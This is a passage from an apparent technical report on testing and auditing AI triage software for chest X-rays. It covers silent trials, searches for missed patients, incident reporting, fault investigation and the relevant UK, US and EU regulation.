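The examples show that results can change sharply after an update that looks routine, although neither tool was a triage system and neither update removed a condition. If an update renamed "consolidation" so that it no longer matched the priority table, rerunning the pneumonia cases would reveal the mismatch the same day.

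The hospital should keep its test cases and rerun them whenever it changes the AI software, the scanners, the image processing or the priority settings. It should add cases when it extends the software to a new group of patients, such as emergency department patients. The College's 2024 guidance asks hospitals to agree with the supplier on how often updates will come and how staff will evaluate them, and to record the versions of the equipment that feeds images to the AI. Retesting takes staff time, which the College advises hospitals to budget for from the start.

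### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the software runs in shadow mode, with its output hidden, as it did in Greater Manchester. The team then compares that output with the radiology reports or, better, with the patients' eventual diagnoses. The College recommends this as a standard step before live use.

A silent trial has an advantage over a set of chosen cases. Because it uses whichever patients arrive, it can reveal a condition that the working group forgot to put in the coverage table.

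A silent trial can also show that a model doesn't work at all in its new setting. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is caused by a blockage. Its AUC had been 0.90, but on new patients it was 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney was obstructed and in the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

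Smaller problems are probably more common. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's breast screening software on 9,266 cases at 12 NHS sites, in which the software did not affect care. The new cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the team had to reset the software's threshold.

Many silent trials would do little to reveal a missing category. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, found 75 such studies published since 2015. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the output against what was wrong with the patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says there are no formal guidelines for running these trials, which the researchers want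 to become mandatory.

### A silent trial with 63,083 chest X-rays

In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested whether hospitals could safely move chest X-rays down the queue when the Annalise Enterprise software classified them as normal. They ran the software silently for 12 months at five NHS hospital sites. Of 63,083 adult X-rays, it classified 50,661 as abnormal and 12,422 as normal.

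Experts reviewed cases where the software and the radiology report disagreed. They identified 31 clinically significant misses, meaning X-rays that the software had wrongly called normal and that showed something important. The size of that number depends on what we divide it by:

```
share of all X-rays            = 31 / 63,083 = 0.05%
share of those called normal   = 31 / 12,422 = 0.25%
```

Storey and colleagues give the rate of these misses as 0.05%, or about one in 2,000. That figure includes the 50,661 X-rays that the software called abnormal, which could not have been misses of this kind and so lower the rate. For a patient whose X-ray has moved down the queue, the relevant rate is one in 400, based on the other 12,422 X-rays. Neither rate is the chance that the software misses a seriously ill patient, because calculating that requires the number of seriously ill patients.

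One in 400 is still a low rate, and most of the misses involved subtle or overlapping lesions. These look like ordinary detection errors, so they are not evidence of omitted categories. A missing label would more typically cause the software to pass a group of obvious abnormalities, all of the same kind, as normal.

The rate was low partly because the software called 80% of the X-rays abnormal. Its specificity was only 35%, so it flagged about two-thirds of the X-rays with normal reports. Software that flags so many X-rays will catch some patients with unlisted conditions by accident.

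The trial also tested how well the system sorted normal X-rays from abnormal ones, which is a different task from ranking urgent findings. If a hospital's priority settings have no entry for consolidation, our patient's X-ray could be among the 50,661 "abnormal" ones and still wait in the routine queue. Before relying on a result like this one, a hospital would have to run a silent trial of its own priority settings and record the priority level each X-ray would have received.

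Language software labelled the radiology reports for the trial, and the experts excluded 412 cases because the label was wrong. Going by the published percentages, the triage system called roughly 750 X-rays normal when their reports had been labelled abnormal. If the 412 came from that group, as seems likely, more than half of the apparent misses were errors in reading the reports. A team that skips the expert review could easily spend weeks investigating gaps that don't exist.

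### Starting from the patients instead of the flags

A silent trial can fail to reveal a missing condition if the team chooses which cases to review from the software's findings. The College's 2024 guidance suggests reviewing a sample of cases for each abnormality to estimate false alarms. This works well for that purpose, but if the software has no label for a condition, reviewers will have no findings of that condition to sample.

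The 2026 guidance includes two ways to audit pneumothorax detection, beginning in shadow mode. The simpler audit checks only the X-rays that the AI flagged, to see whether each flag was correct, so it can't find missed patients. The more thorough audit searches the radiology reports for pneumothorax, leaves out phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and compares the remaining cases with the AI's output.

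A hospital could extend the thorough audit to every row of its coverage table. It could also identify the patients who needed urgent treatment but whom the software would have ranked as routine, and group them by diagnosis. Suppose the software ranked 3 of 40 pneumothorax patients and 117 of 120 pneumonia patients as routine. The missed pneumothoraces are probably ordinary errors, but the missed pneumonias suggest that the condition is absent from the software's settings or training data. The three pneumonia patients who did get priority may have had another finding that the software could detect.

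This is a form of error auditing, except that each miss already has a diagnosis attached. The audit depends on that diagnosis being right. If the diagnosis comes from the radiology report and the radiologist also overlooked the disease, the case will count as a correct negative. Discharge diagnoses and later scans can correct some of these errors, but they take longer to collect.

### What a silent trial cannot show

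Rare conditions may not appear during the trial. The table shows the chance that a trial includes no cases at all of a condition, assuming that cases occur independently:

| How common the condition is | 300 X-rays | 5,000 X-rays | 63,083 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 61% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 95% | 53% |

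Small samples are common. Castilla and colleagues mention that NeuralMed typically surveys 300 consecutive X-rays when it installs TRIA at a new site. Several of these surveys included no cases of pleural effusion, nodules or pneumothorax, none of which is rare.

A trial as large as Storey and colleagues' still has about an even chance of including no cases of a condition that affects one X-ray in 100,000, and one or two cases would be weak evidence of how the system handles it. For rare conditions, a hospital has to add known cases from its archive or from other hospitals, which isn't possible for a disease that doesn't exist yet. Bramley and colleagues took a similar approach, using cancers from a registry because their silent trial was too short.

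A trial that runs only in summer may also include few cases of severe pneumonia. The NHS trial avoided this problem by running for a full year.

A silent trial also leaves the worklist in its usual order, so nobody waits longer and the team can't observe how much the AI would delay unflagged patients. The team can estimate that delay by putting the share of flagged X-rays into the queueing formulas. In the earlier example of one radiologist receiving 8 scans an hour, giving priority to 80% of them would increase the average wait for the rest from 24 minutes to 67.

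The software's effect on staff is harder to estimate in a silent trial because its output is hidden. Radiologists can't be influenced by a missing flag, and radiographers keep phoning about abnormalities because they have no software to rely on. In the College's hypothetical case, a silent trial might have revealed that the software didn't prioritise children. But the radiographer would still have phoned about the child's bleed during the trial, so this fallback would have appeared to work.

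Before going live, a hospital can test some of these reactions by showing staff old cases with the AI's output, including some that the AI wrongly ranks as routine. But staff know they are being watched during the test, and they may check more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift.

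## Finding missed patients once the system is in use

After a hospital switches on its triage software, the flagged patients are the easiest to check. Suppose staff review 200 flags in a month and find 150 of them correct, a positive predictive value of 75%. That figure would be the same whether 30 or 300 other patients had pneumonia that month and got no flag because the priority settings have no row for consolidation.

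Watching for changes over time doesn't help much either. A sudden fall in the share of X-rays flagged can reveal a recent fault, but there will be no fall if a condition has been missing from the system since the first day.

Staff therefore have to look for missed patients among those the software did not flag. They can compare its output with final reports or diagnoses, review a sample of unflagged cases, or check incident reports. Some hospitals do little of this. Ten of the people interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* were not monitoring their AI, often because their projects were still at an early stage.

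### Comparing the output with the final report

*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes an automated comparison in one health system, which used Aidoc software on 111,674 urgent CT scans between March 2020 and September 2022. Aidoc looked for three conditions: bleeding inside the skull, fractures of the neck, and clots in the lung's arteries. Language software read the radiologists' reports, and the quality team received an email about any scan that met three criteria:

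- The radiologist's report was negative.
- Aidoc gave a high probability that the scan was positive.
- Nobody had opened Aidoc's result.

Aidoc marked 12,412 scans as positive, and 46 of them met all three criteria. A second review confirmed a missed diagnosis in 26 of the 46.

This workflow can catch a radiologist's mistakes with little extra work, since it needed only 46 reviews in two and a half years. It can't catch the software's own misses, because every search starts from a positive AI result. The other 99,262 scans could never trigger an email, so if one of them showed a tear in the aorta, which was not among Aidoc's three targets, the workflow would not have found it.

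A hospital can reverse the search and look for reports that mention a target condition in scans the software passed as negative. That finds the software's ordinary misses, but still only for conditions on its list. To find an omitted condition, the search has to cover every urgent diagnosis:

| Purpose of the search | Report mentions | Software result | Finds pneumonia if it isn't a target? |
|---|---|---|---|
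| Radiologist's misses | No target condition | Target condition detected | No |
| Software's ordinary misses | A target condition | Target condition not detected | No |
| Omitted conditions | Any urgent condition | No priority given | Yes |

The last search uses the priority that the X-ray received, which matters for our patient. If the software and the radiologist both find consolidation, a comparison of findings will record agreement, even though the X-ray waited in the routine queue. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a comparison of findings at two centres, where the software and the reports disagreed on 20.1% and 24.6% of X-rays. A missing row in the priority settings would not have increased either figure.

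### Searching for every urgent diagnosis

The broad search works much like the audit of a silent trial, but it runs continuously on live cases:

1. Each day, a program collects the final reports of all X-rays that the triage software left unflagged.
2. Language software marks every report that describes something urgent.
3. A clinician checks the marked reports and discards the false alarms.
4. Staff group the confirmed cases by diagnosis and record how long each patient waited.

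If the settings have no row for consolidation, pneumonia will soon top the list.

The second step used to be the hard one. According to *Evaluating the Role of GPT-4 and GPT-4o*, earlier tools for searching reports looked for only a few specific conditions, such as pneumonia or pneumothorax. These tools could easily leave out the same diseases as the triage software. The paper tests whether language models can pick out any chest X-ray report that needs further assessment.

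A list written by someone other than the supplier reduces that risk. In *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, researchers gave a language model the American Society of Neuroradiology's list of critical findings and asked it to mark any report that could plausibly contain one. Experts put its sensitivity at 99.9%. The model screened reports written by AI, so the figure may not apply to radiologists' reports, which can be terse or ambiguous. A chest X-ray department would need an equivalent list. It could start with the rows of its coverage table and add an instruction to mark anything else that looks urgent.

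False alarms are the main drawback. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* includes a calculation for a related task, finding mistakes in reports. If 1% of reports contain a mistake and the model has a specificity of 90%, it raises about ten false alarms for every correct one. In a test on 10,000 real reports, GPT-4 raised about 15 false alarms for every correct one.

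The same calculation applies to a search for urgent diagnoses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 unflagged reports describe something urgent. At 90% specificity, each search would give staff 990 false alarms to read, compared with 99 at 99% specificity. Reading a report takes much less time than reading an X-ray, so even 990 may be manageable for a monthly audit.

### What a large comparison found

The LungIMPACT trial gives an idea of the workload when experts look at the images again. The software and the report disagreed about some finding on 28,261 X-rays, and experts reviewed 26,505 of these. They recommended some action in 4,994 cases, or 19%. (The trial's abstract gives 6,750 actionable cases, but this appears to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.)

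Woznitza and colleagues skipped those 1,756 because they had capped reviews at 1,000 for each category they considered less serious. A cap is sensible when experts are scarce, but a hospital looking for omissions should first check that none of the "less serious" categories contains an urgent condition under a vague name.

In the trial, nodules and pneumothorax had their own categories, while "other" held findings that fit no other category. In the reviewed cases, the software correctly marked 1,068 "other" findings and missed 2,567, a sensitivity of 29%, compared with 79% for nodules. The missed "other" findings made up 44% of all missed findings, and 29 lung cancers later came to light among them. A sensitivity this low could come from one omitted condition or from weak performance on dozens of minor ones. A hospital with a similar result would have to split "other" into separate diagnoses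 to find out which.

As in a silent trial, the comparison doesn't find a missed patient when the radiologist and the software both call the X-ray normal. This happened with 33 patients with lung cancer in LungIMPACT.

For pneumonia, a hospital would do best to use both the radiology reports and the diagnosis codes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for pneumonia detection in radiology reports via text analysis*, point out that most pneumonia studies using a well-known intensive care database identify patients by codes alone, which may select them less precisely. A code can identify a patient whose consolidation the radiologist overlooked, and the report helps show whether the X-ray had anything for the software to detect.

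Symptom checkers are harder to audit this way because a patient who stays at home has no final report. The supplier or health service would have to link the tool's advice to later visits and admissions.

### Reviewing unflagged cases at random

In a random review, a clinician reads a sample of unflagged cases without seeing the software's output. The review doesn't depend on an earlier diagnosis, so it can find patients whom both the software and the first reader missed.

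Finding missed patients matters most where software reports some X-rays on its own. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain that hospitals would then lose their usual audits, which compare the software with a radiologist. They suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI calls normal. UK law currently requires a human to sign off every report, so this is a proposal for a future service.

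If the review finds no misses, the hospital still needs to know how many there could be. Suppose a share *p* of unflagged X-rays are misses. The chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is:

```
chance of no misses = (1 − p)^n
```

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For a large sample, it is almost exactly 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If there are no misses in 3,000 X-rays, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A single miss would raise it to about 1 in 630.

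Reviewing 3,000 X-rays at 6 minutes each would take 300 hours of a radiologist's time. Even then, a hospital with 100,000 unflagged X-rays a year could miss up to 100 patients among them and still be within the bound.

Omitted conditions turn up much sooner when they are common. If 4% of unflagged X-rays show pneumonia, a random sample of 100 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. A hospital that has left consolidation out of its settings could discover the omission in an afternoon or two.

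Even lung cancer is too rare among unflagged X-rays for a small random sample to find it reliably. Bramley and colleagues estimate that with Greater Manchester's final list of findings, radiologists would have to report 1,895 unflagged X-rays to find one visible lung cancer. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged X-rays has about a one in five chance of containing no visible lung cancers.

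### Why rare conditions need a targeted sample

Suppose 20 of the hospital's 100,000 unflagged X-rays show free air from a perforated bowel, which the software has no label for. A random sample of 3,000 has a 55% chance of including none of the 20. The review could therefore find nothing wrong even though the software misses this condition in every patient who has it.

Staff could instead review X-rays that doctors requested for sudden abdominal pain. If 400 such X-rays include 15 of the 20 perforated bowels, a random sample of 100 of them has about a 99% chance of containing at least one.

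That approach requires somebody to suspect perforated bowel. A hospital can look more widely by sampling unflagged patients who died, went to intensive care or came back to the emergency department soon afterwards. These patients are more likely to have had something urgent, so the sample could reveal a condition nobody had listed.

The share of misses will be much higher in a targeted sample than among ordinary patients, so staff shouldn't report it as the software's overall miss rate. A sensible programme would estimate the overall rate from a modest random sample and use targeted samples to look for gaps.

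### What incident reports contain

Incident reports can reveal a problem that no audit was designed to find, because anyone who notices a harmed patient can file one. In the US, many go to MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems. Analyses of MAUDE show that its reports often contain little information.

Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated With FDA Medical Device Reports*, reviewed 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that 108 (25%) were potentially related to AI and that 148 (34%) had too little information to tell.

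Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. All of the reports lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for almost two-thirds of the reports. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, and some manufacturers may report more diligently than others, so these two products were not necessarily the most dangerous.

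Reports about single patients are also poorly suited to finding faults that appear only across a group. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease when only 30 have it. No individual prediction is clearly wrong, so nobody has a malfunction to report. It would be just as hard to notice from one patient at a time that the software handles a subtype badly.

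Of 266 reports about machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2021, 184 concerned a single mammography device, and most of those described mechanical or image-capture problems. Mistakes in how people used a device made up 7% of the 266 reports but were about four times as likely to have caused harm.

### Reports that describe an omitted category

Those 266 reports include five from people who used a home heart monitor during a heart attack. The device can detect several abnormal rhythms but not heart attacks, and it reported a normal rhythm for all five. One had a completely blocked artery and delayed going to hospital because the device "said nothing was wrong".

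This closely resembles our pneumonia example. The device correctly reported a normal rhythm, had no output for the disease the patient had, and influenced a decision about how urgently to get help. The manufacturer attributed the events to user error, since it tells users in the instructions that the device doesn't detect heart attacks.

The microbe identification machine may provide more examples. It compares a sample with stored profiles of known microbes, and most of the 319 reports about it involved misidentification. Babic and colleagues say that many of these errors appear to stem from limitations in the stored profiles. A microbe with no profile would be an omitted category. However, the reports rarely make clear how serious the error was or whether the software caused it.

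In its 2022 letter *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA warned health care providers about a similar gap in hospital triage software. It said that software for detecting blocked brain arteries may not cover all of those arteries, and that information from real-world use suggested providers might not know what the software was intended for. Yet none of the 266 reports concerned this type of software, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that a gap isn't affecting patients.

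### Why so few reports arrive

The Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) reviews incident reports from Pennsylvania hospitals. In most of the sampled reports, AI had helped to prevent or detect a problem, and very few named it as a cause. The Authority warns that the true number could be higher, because staff may not know that a device uses AI, may not mention it by name, or may discover a wrong recommendation only much later. It asks people filing reports to write "AI" in the description, name the software, and describe the full context.

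An omission is especially easy to overlook because staff can attribute a late report, like our patient's, to a busy department and a long queue. Raj Ratwani, who leads a safety research centre at MedStar Health and co-wrote the study by Handley and colleagues, said at an event that staff may blame a problem on "something completely different" from the AI (Healthcare Innovation, *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, 2026). He called his own organisation's reporting option "a weak solution". Duke Health is adding a box to its incident form for staff to mark that an algorithm was involved, but this also relies on staff recognising its involvement.

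In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) collects reports through its Yellow Card scheme. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* lists the agency's examples of software problems, which include false negatives. The agency's guidance also mentions symptom checkers, so a GP could report one that told a patient with pneumonia to stay at home.

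The scheme seems to receive few reports about AI, at least about tools that take notes during appointments. According to HSJ (2026), a British health service publication, the MHRA received five reports about these tools in the 12 months to the start of May 2026, although many GP practices use them. HSJ also entered the 23 registered suppliers on the reporting website, which recognised only three. The agency said people could have used a separate form, and then added the other 20. Note-taking tools aren't triage systems, but a nurse reporting a triage product could also find its supplier missing from the website.

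### Working out why one patient was missed

Suppose a broad search finds our patient, whose X-ray showed pneumonia. The software left the X-ray in the routine queue, and the report came 18 hours later. An investigator has to work out whether pneumonia was missing from the software's settings or training data, the threshold was badly chosen, the data feed was faulty, or the software covers pneumonia but failed to detect it on this X-ray. Each cause needs a different fix.

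The patient's own record narrows down the possibilities, and other pneumonia patients usually settle the matter. The scores in this table are invented, and the supplier tested the software at a threshold of 0.5:

| Cause | Our patient's record | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Data-feed fault | The software never analysed the X-ray | Other X-rays from the same machine are missing too |
| No label | Analysis complete, but no score for consolidation | No patient has ever had a score for consolidation |
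| No row in the priority settings | Consolidation detected, priority routine | The same for everyone with consolidation alone |
| Threshold error | Score 0.62, hospital's threshold 0.80 | Many pneumonias score between 0.5 and 0.8 |
| Gap in training or a weak subtype | Score 0.08 | Low scores are concentrated in one form of pneumonia |
| Ordinary miss | Score 0.08 | Most similar patients were flagged |

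**Data feed.** The investigator starts with the software's list of completed analyses and the routing log, which records where the hospital's systems sent each image. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), who monitor 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, describe two data-feed faults there in *State of the AI*. In one, staff changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the routing rule no longer matched it and the algorithm's weekly run count fell to zero. In the other, a change to the technical systems cut off an algorithm that outlines the prostate.

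Neither was a triage tool, but an X-ray that never reaches triage software also gets no flag. The Mayo team noticed both faults from a weekly email of run counts and from charts of the normal range. The total count would be less useful if one of a hospital's ten X-ray machines stopped sending images, since it would fall by only about a tenth. Separate counts for each machine would show the fault. Run counts can't reveal an omitted condition, because the software still analyses X-rays of patients who have it.

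**Labels and priority settings.** Next, the investigator needs the software's full output for the X-ray, the label list for the version in use that day, and a copy of the priority settings from that day, since someone may have edited them later. In Greater Manchester, Bramley and colleagues exported a result for each of the 124 findings on every X-ray. A log like that would show whether the software had detected our patient's consolidation, which the investigator couldn't tell from a log that recorded only the final priority, "routine".

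The worklist's log is also worth checking. If the software marked an X-ray "urgent" but the X-ray did not move up the list, the fault lies in the connection between the software and the worklist.

To recognise a threshold error, the investigator needs the score as well as the yes-or-no result. They can then apply the supplier's lower threshold to past scores and count how many more pneumonias it would have flagged and how many more false alarms it would have raised. If the software stores only "present" or "absent", as some products may, the hospital will have to ask the supplier for the scores.

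A very low score for the label that obviously fits is the hardest result to interpret, because one patient can't show whether it reflects a training gap or an ordinary miss. The investigator has to collect similar X-rays. Suppose the software normally flags 90% of pneumonias but missed 4 of the last 10 faint ones. If faint pneumonias were no harder for it to detect than the rest, it would miss 4 or more out of 10 only about 1% of the time.

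An investigator who tries enough ways of grouping patients, by age, scanner, ward and so on, will eventually find a group in which the system seems to do badly just by chance, so the pattern needs to hold up in a fresh set of patients. Even if it does, the X-rays alone won't show whether the system misses faint pneumonias because its training data contained too few of them or because they are hard to see. The supplier's training records can help show whether there were too few, and asking radiologists to read the same images can help show how hard they are to see.

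Finally, the investigator can test the explanation by changing one thing in a test copy of the system and rerunning our patient's X-ray. If adding a row for consolidation moves the X-ray to "urgent", the missing row was the cause. If it stays "routine", there may be a second fault. For example, a patient whose consolidation scored 0.62 against a threshold of 0.80 would still get no flag after the hospital added the row. The investigator should therefore complete all the checks even when an early one finds a fault.

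## Correcting the gap and assigning responsibility

Suppose the investigator finds that the hospital's priority settings have no row for consolidation. Somebody could add the row in a few minutes, but other patients with pneumonia are already waiting in the routine queue, earlier ones may have been harmed, and a hasty change could delay patients whom the software currently handles well.

### Protecting the patients who are waiting

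The software has already recorded consolidation on the affected X-rays, so staff can list every unreported X-ray with that finding and ask a radiologist to read those next. If the model had no label for consolidation, staff would instead have to look at the waiting images themselves or search the X-ray requests for words like "fever" and "cough".

The hospital also has to decide whether to leave prioritisation switched on. In the earlier example of one radiologist receiving 8 scans an hour, with 20% of them flagged, switching it off would shorten our patient's wait by less than 5 minutes on average and lengthen the wait for a patient with a pneumothorax by about 18 minutes.

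Suspension makes more sense if staff don't yet know what else is missing, or if no human reads the unflagged cases. A symptom checker that tells pneumonia patients to stay at home shouldn't keep giving that advice while its supplier fixes it.

Another option is to leave the software on and have someone glance at every unflagged X-ray. At a minute each, this would take 6.4 minutes of every hour in the example. If the radiologist did it, their reading load would rise from 48 to more than 54 minutes an hour, and the average wait for a full reading would more than double. A radiographer is a better choice because they already see the image when taking it. Emergency doctors can also mark suspected pneumonia as urgent by hand, which works with any product that never lowers an existing priority.

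### Finding and telling the patients already affected

The search of past cases should go back to the day the row disappeared, or to the day the system went live if the row never existed. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises organisations to record which AI tools and versions they were using at a particular time. A hospital that also keeps dated copies of its priority settings can quickly find when the gap began.

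Most of the patients in the search will have come to no harm. In this invented example, each row is part of the one above it:

| Group | Patients |
|---|---|
| Unflagged X-rays since the system went live | 24,000 |
| Report describes pneumonia | 960 |
| Report came more than four hours after the patient arrived | 400 |
| No antibiotic before the report | 90 |

The last step is to remove patients whose doctors had already started treatment, since a late report probably made little difference to them. A clinician then reads the other 90 records and judges whether the delay caused harm. Patients who went home without antibiotics need a call before the review ends, because some could still be untreated.

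Healthcare providers in England have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell the patient, apologise and follow up in writing if an incident causes moderate or worse harm. To be honest with our patient, the hospital would need to explain that software ranked the X-ray as routine. Saying only that the department was busy would hide the part of the failure that the hospital can fix.

The supplier also needs to know, since other hospitals may have the same gap. Under rules introduced in June 2025, suppliers of medical devices in Great Britain must report serious incidents to the MHRA, investigate them, take corrective action and send field safety notices to affected customers (MHRA, *Call for Evidence*, 2025). They must also report significant increases in incidents that would not need reporting individually, which could help when a gap causes many short delays but few obvious injuries.

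If the hospital wrote its own priority table, the supplier may say the device worked correctly. The hospital should still warn any trusts that share its configuration. The five trusts in the Royal Surrey's network, for example, share one. NHS Resolution asks to be told early about potential claims involving AI.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Repair | Who can make it | Main cost |
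|---|---|---|---|
| No row in the priority settings | Add the row | Hospital, or the supplier if it controls the table | More X-rays at the front of the queue |
| Threshold too high | Lower it | Hospital or supplier, depending on the product | More false alarms |
| No label, or too few training images | Add labelled cases and retrain | Supplier | New evidence, and possibly worse results on existing conditions |
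| Weak subtype | Split the label or retrain for the subtype | Supplier | Relabelling, with fewer images for each label |
| No repair available soon | Keep the limit and send these patients elsewhere | Hospital | Staff time |

**Adding a row.** This is the cheapest repair, but it makes other patients wait longer. If consolidation raises the share of flagged X-rays from 20% to 30%, the average waits in the example become:

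| Patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation only | 28.6 min | 6.3 min |
| Already flagged | 5.7 min | 6.3 min |
| Still unflagged | 28.6 min | 31.6 min |

That trade-off looks good, but it gets worse with each extra finding, and the patients still unflagged could include someone with another omitted condition.

Adding the row also leaves the rule itself unchanged, so the next missing row would fail just as quietly. The supplier could change the rule to make the omission visible:

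```
for each finding that the model detected:
    if the finding has no row in the priority table:
        alert the imaging team
        treat it as urgent until someone assigns a level
```

A hospital could still choose "routine" for scarring, but somebody would have to enter that choice. If an update renamed consolidation, staff would get a burst of alerts on the first day instead of a string of late reports.

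A hospital can supply labelled X-rays, but it normally can't retrain a commercial model. The supplier has to collect the images, have experts label them, train the model and test every finding again. Retraining can also worsen performance on the old findings. CheXseen reported slightly worse results with a longer label list on the findings that both lists included.

A supplier could split the label "pneumonia" into "dense consolidation" and "faint opacity", then set a lower threshold for the faint form. Getting enough images would be difficult. Only 10 of the 50 pneumonia patients in the earlier example had the faint form, so at that rate a test set with 50 faint cases would need about 250 pneumonia patients. If faint pneumonia is hard to see, extra labels may not help much, just as GEORGE did not improve results on the hardest skin lesions.

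Sometimes it makes sense to leave the software unchanged and have a person read certain patients' scans instead. This works when staff can identify those patients before the X-ray result is known. A hospital can send every child's scan straight to a person because it knows the child's age, but it doesn't know in advance which adults have pneumonia. Software that detects unfamiliar cases could in principle identify such patients, but tests so far give little reason to rely on it for a new disease.

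### Retesting before the system goes back to normal

The hospital should run the old and new versions on the same saved X-rays and compare them one condition at a time. Suppose a retrained model gives these results:

| Condition | Patients a year | Flagged, old version | Flagged, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 400 | 0% | 90% |
| Pneumothorax | 50 | 96% | 90% |

The new version would flag 360 more patients with pneumonia and 3 fewer with pneumothorax, and most hospitals would want the update. But an untreated pneumothorax can kill quickly, so the team should first check whether a lower threshold would catch those three patients and how many false alarms it would add.

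If a model flags 45 of 50 X-rays after retraining, down from 48, the drop could easily be chance, and a team that compared only the totals might dismiss it. The team would learn more by looking at the individual X-rays that lost their flag. If all three show a small pneumothorax without a chest drain, the retraining may have made the model worse at detecting that subtype while repairing the old gap.

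After a few days in shadow mode, the hospital can switch on the corrected version. Each week, staff can compare the number of patients flagged for consolidation with the number of reports that describe pneumonia. NHS Resolution also advises organisations to control who may change the monitoring thresholds and to document how they do so. The same practice would suit the priority table, where someone trying to shorten the urgent queue could otherwise delete the new row months later.

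### Clinical safety standards in England

Two NHS standards cover this kind of risk. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use them. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must have a proportionate process for managing clinical risk, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Hospitals must assess and manage the risks of putting the system into use.

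The main document under both standards is the clinical safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a health IT system is acceptably safe in its setting. A hazard log supports it by listing what could go wrong, how badly it could hurt a patient, and what reduces the risk. Our patient's case belongs in both organisations' logs:

| | Supplier's log | Hospital's log |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A detected finding has no priority | A patient with pneumonia waits in the routine queue |
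| Possible cause | A customer leaves a row empty | The project team considered only cancer |
| Control | The software alerts staff to the empty row | A maximum wait, and pneumonia test cases after every change |

Official pages differ on how binding the standards are. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, last reviewed in January 2023, describes them as legally required. According to the more precise review page, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, 4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160, both from 2018. A change in the law in July 2025 replaced that duty with "must comply", and another in February 2026 allowed such duties to cover IT providers too. NHS England expects future revisions to use these stronger powers, but the existing versions still carry only the duty to "have regard".

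Both standards are being revised, and a consultation on them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. Participants in 11 earlier focus groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory. They considered the current compliance checks insufficient and identified gaps in AI governance and monitoring after deployment. A hospital could therefore complete a safety case using 2018-era templates without identifying which conditions the model can't report.

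### Device law in the United States

The FDA classifies radiology triage and notification software as a separate device type in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The rule for this type requires labelling that describes the intended patients and the situations in which the device may fail.

The rule keeps standard care as the default, on the assumption that an unflagged patient is no worse off than without the software. That assumption is reasonable for software that flags one scan in 200 but weaker for software that flags a fifth of all X-rays.

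The intended use also limits what a supplier can fix without going back to the regulator. A predetermined change control plan describes future changes and how the supplier will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the supplier can make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device stays within its intended use. A supplier might use a plan to retrain its pneumothorax detector with more patients who have no chest drain. Adding pneumonia to a product cleared only for pleural effusion and pneumothorax would probably need a new submission, so the missing condition, which is the more serious omission, would take longer to correct.

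Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports that the UK's National Commission also recommends such plans. The MHRA intends to publish draft guidance on them by December 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess it. The software falls into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death.

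The Regulation defines a device's intended purpose by what the supplier states on the label and in the instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. Advertising help with "pneumonia" in a brochure could therefore widen the purpose of a product that detects only consolidation. Even when the intended purpose is narrow, suppliers must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as hospitals using the software more broadly.

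The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those used to triage emergency patients. Suppliers must look for gaps in their training data and work out how to address them. Hospitals must follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system. If a hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

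Those duties don't apply yet. An amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

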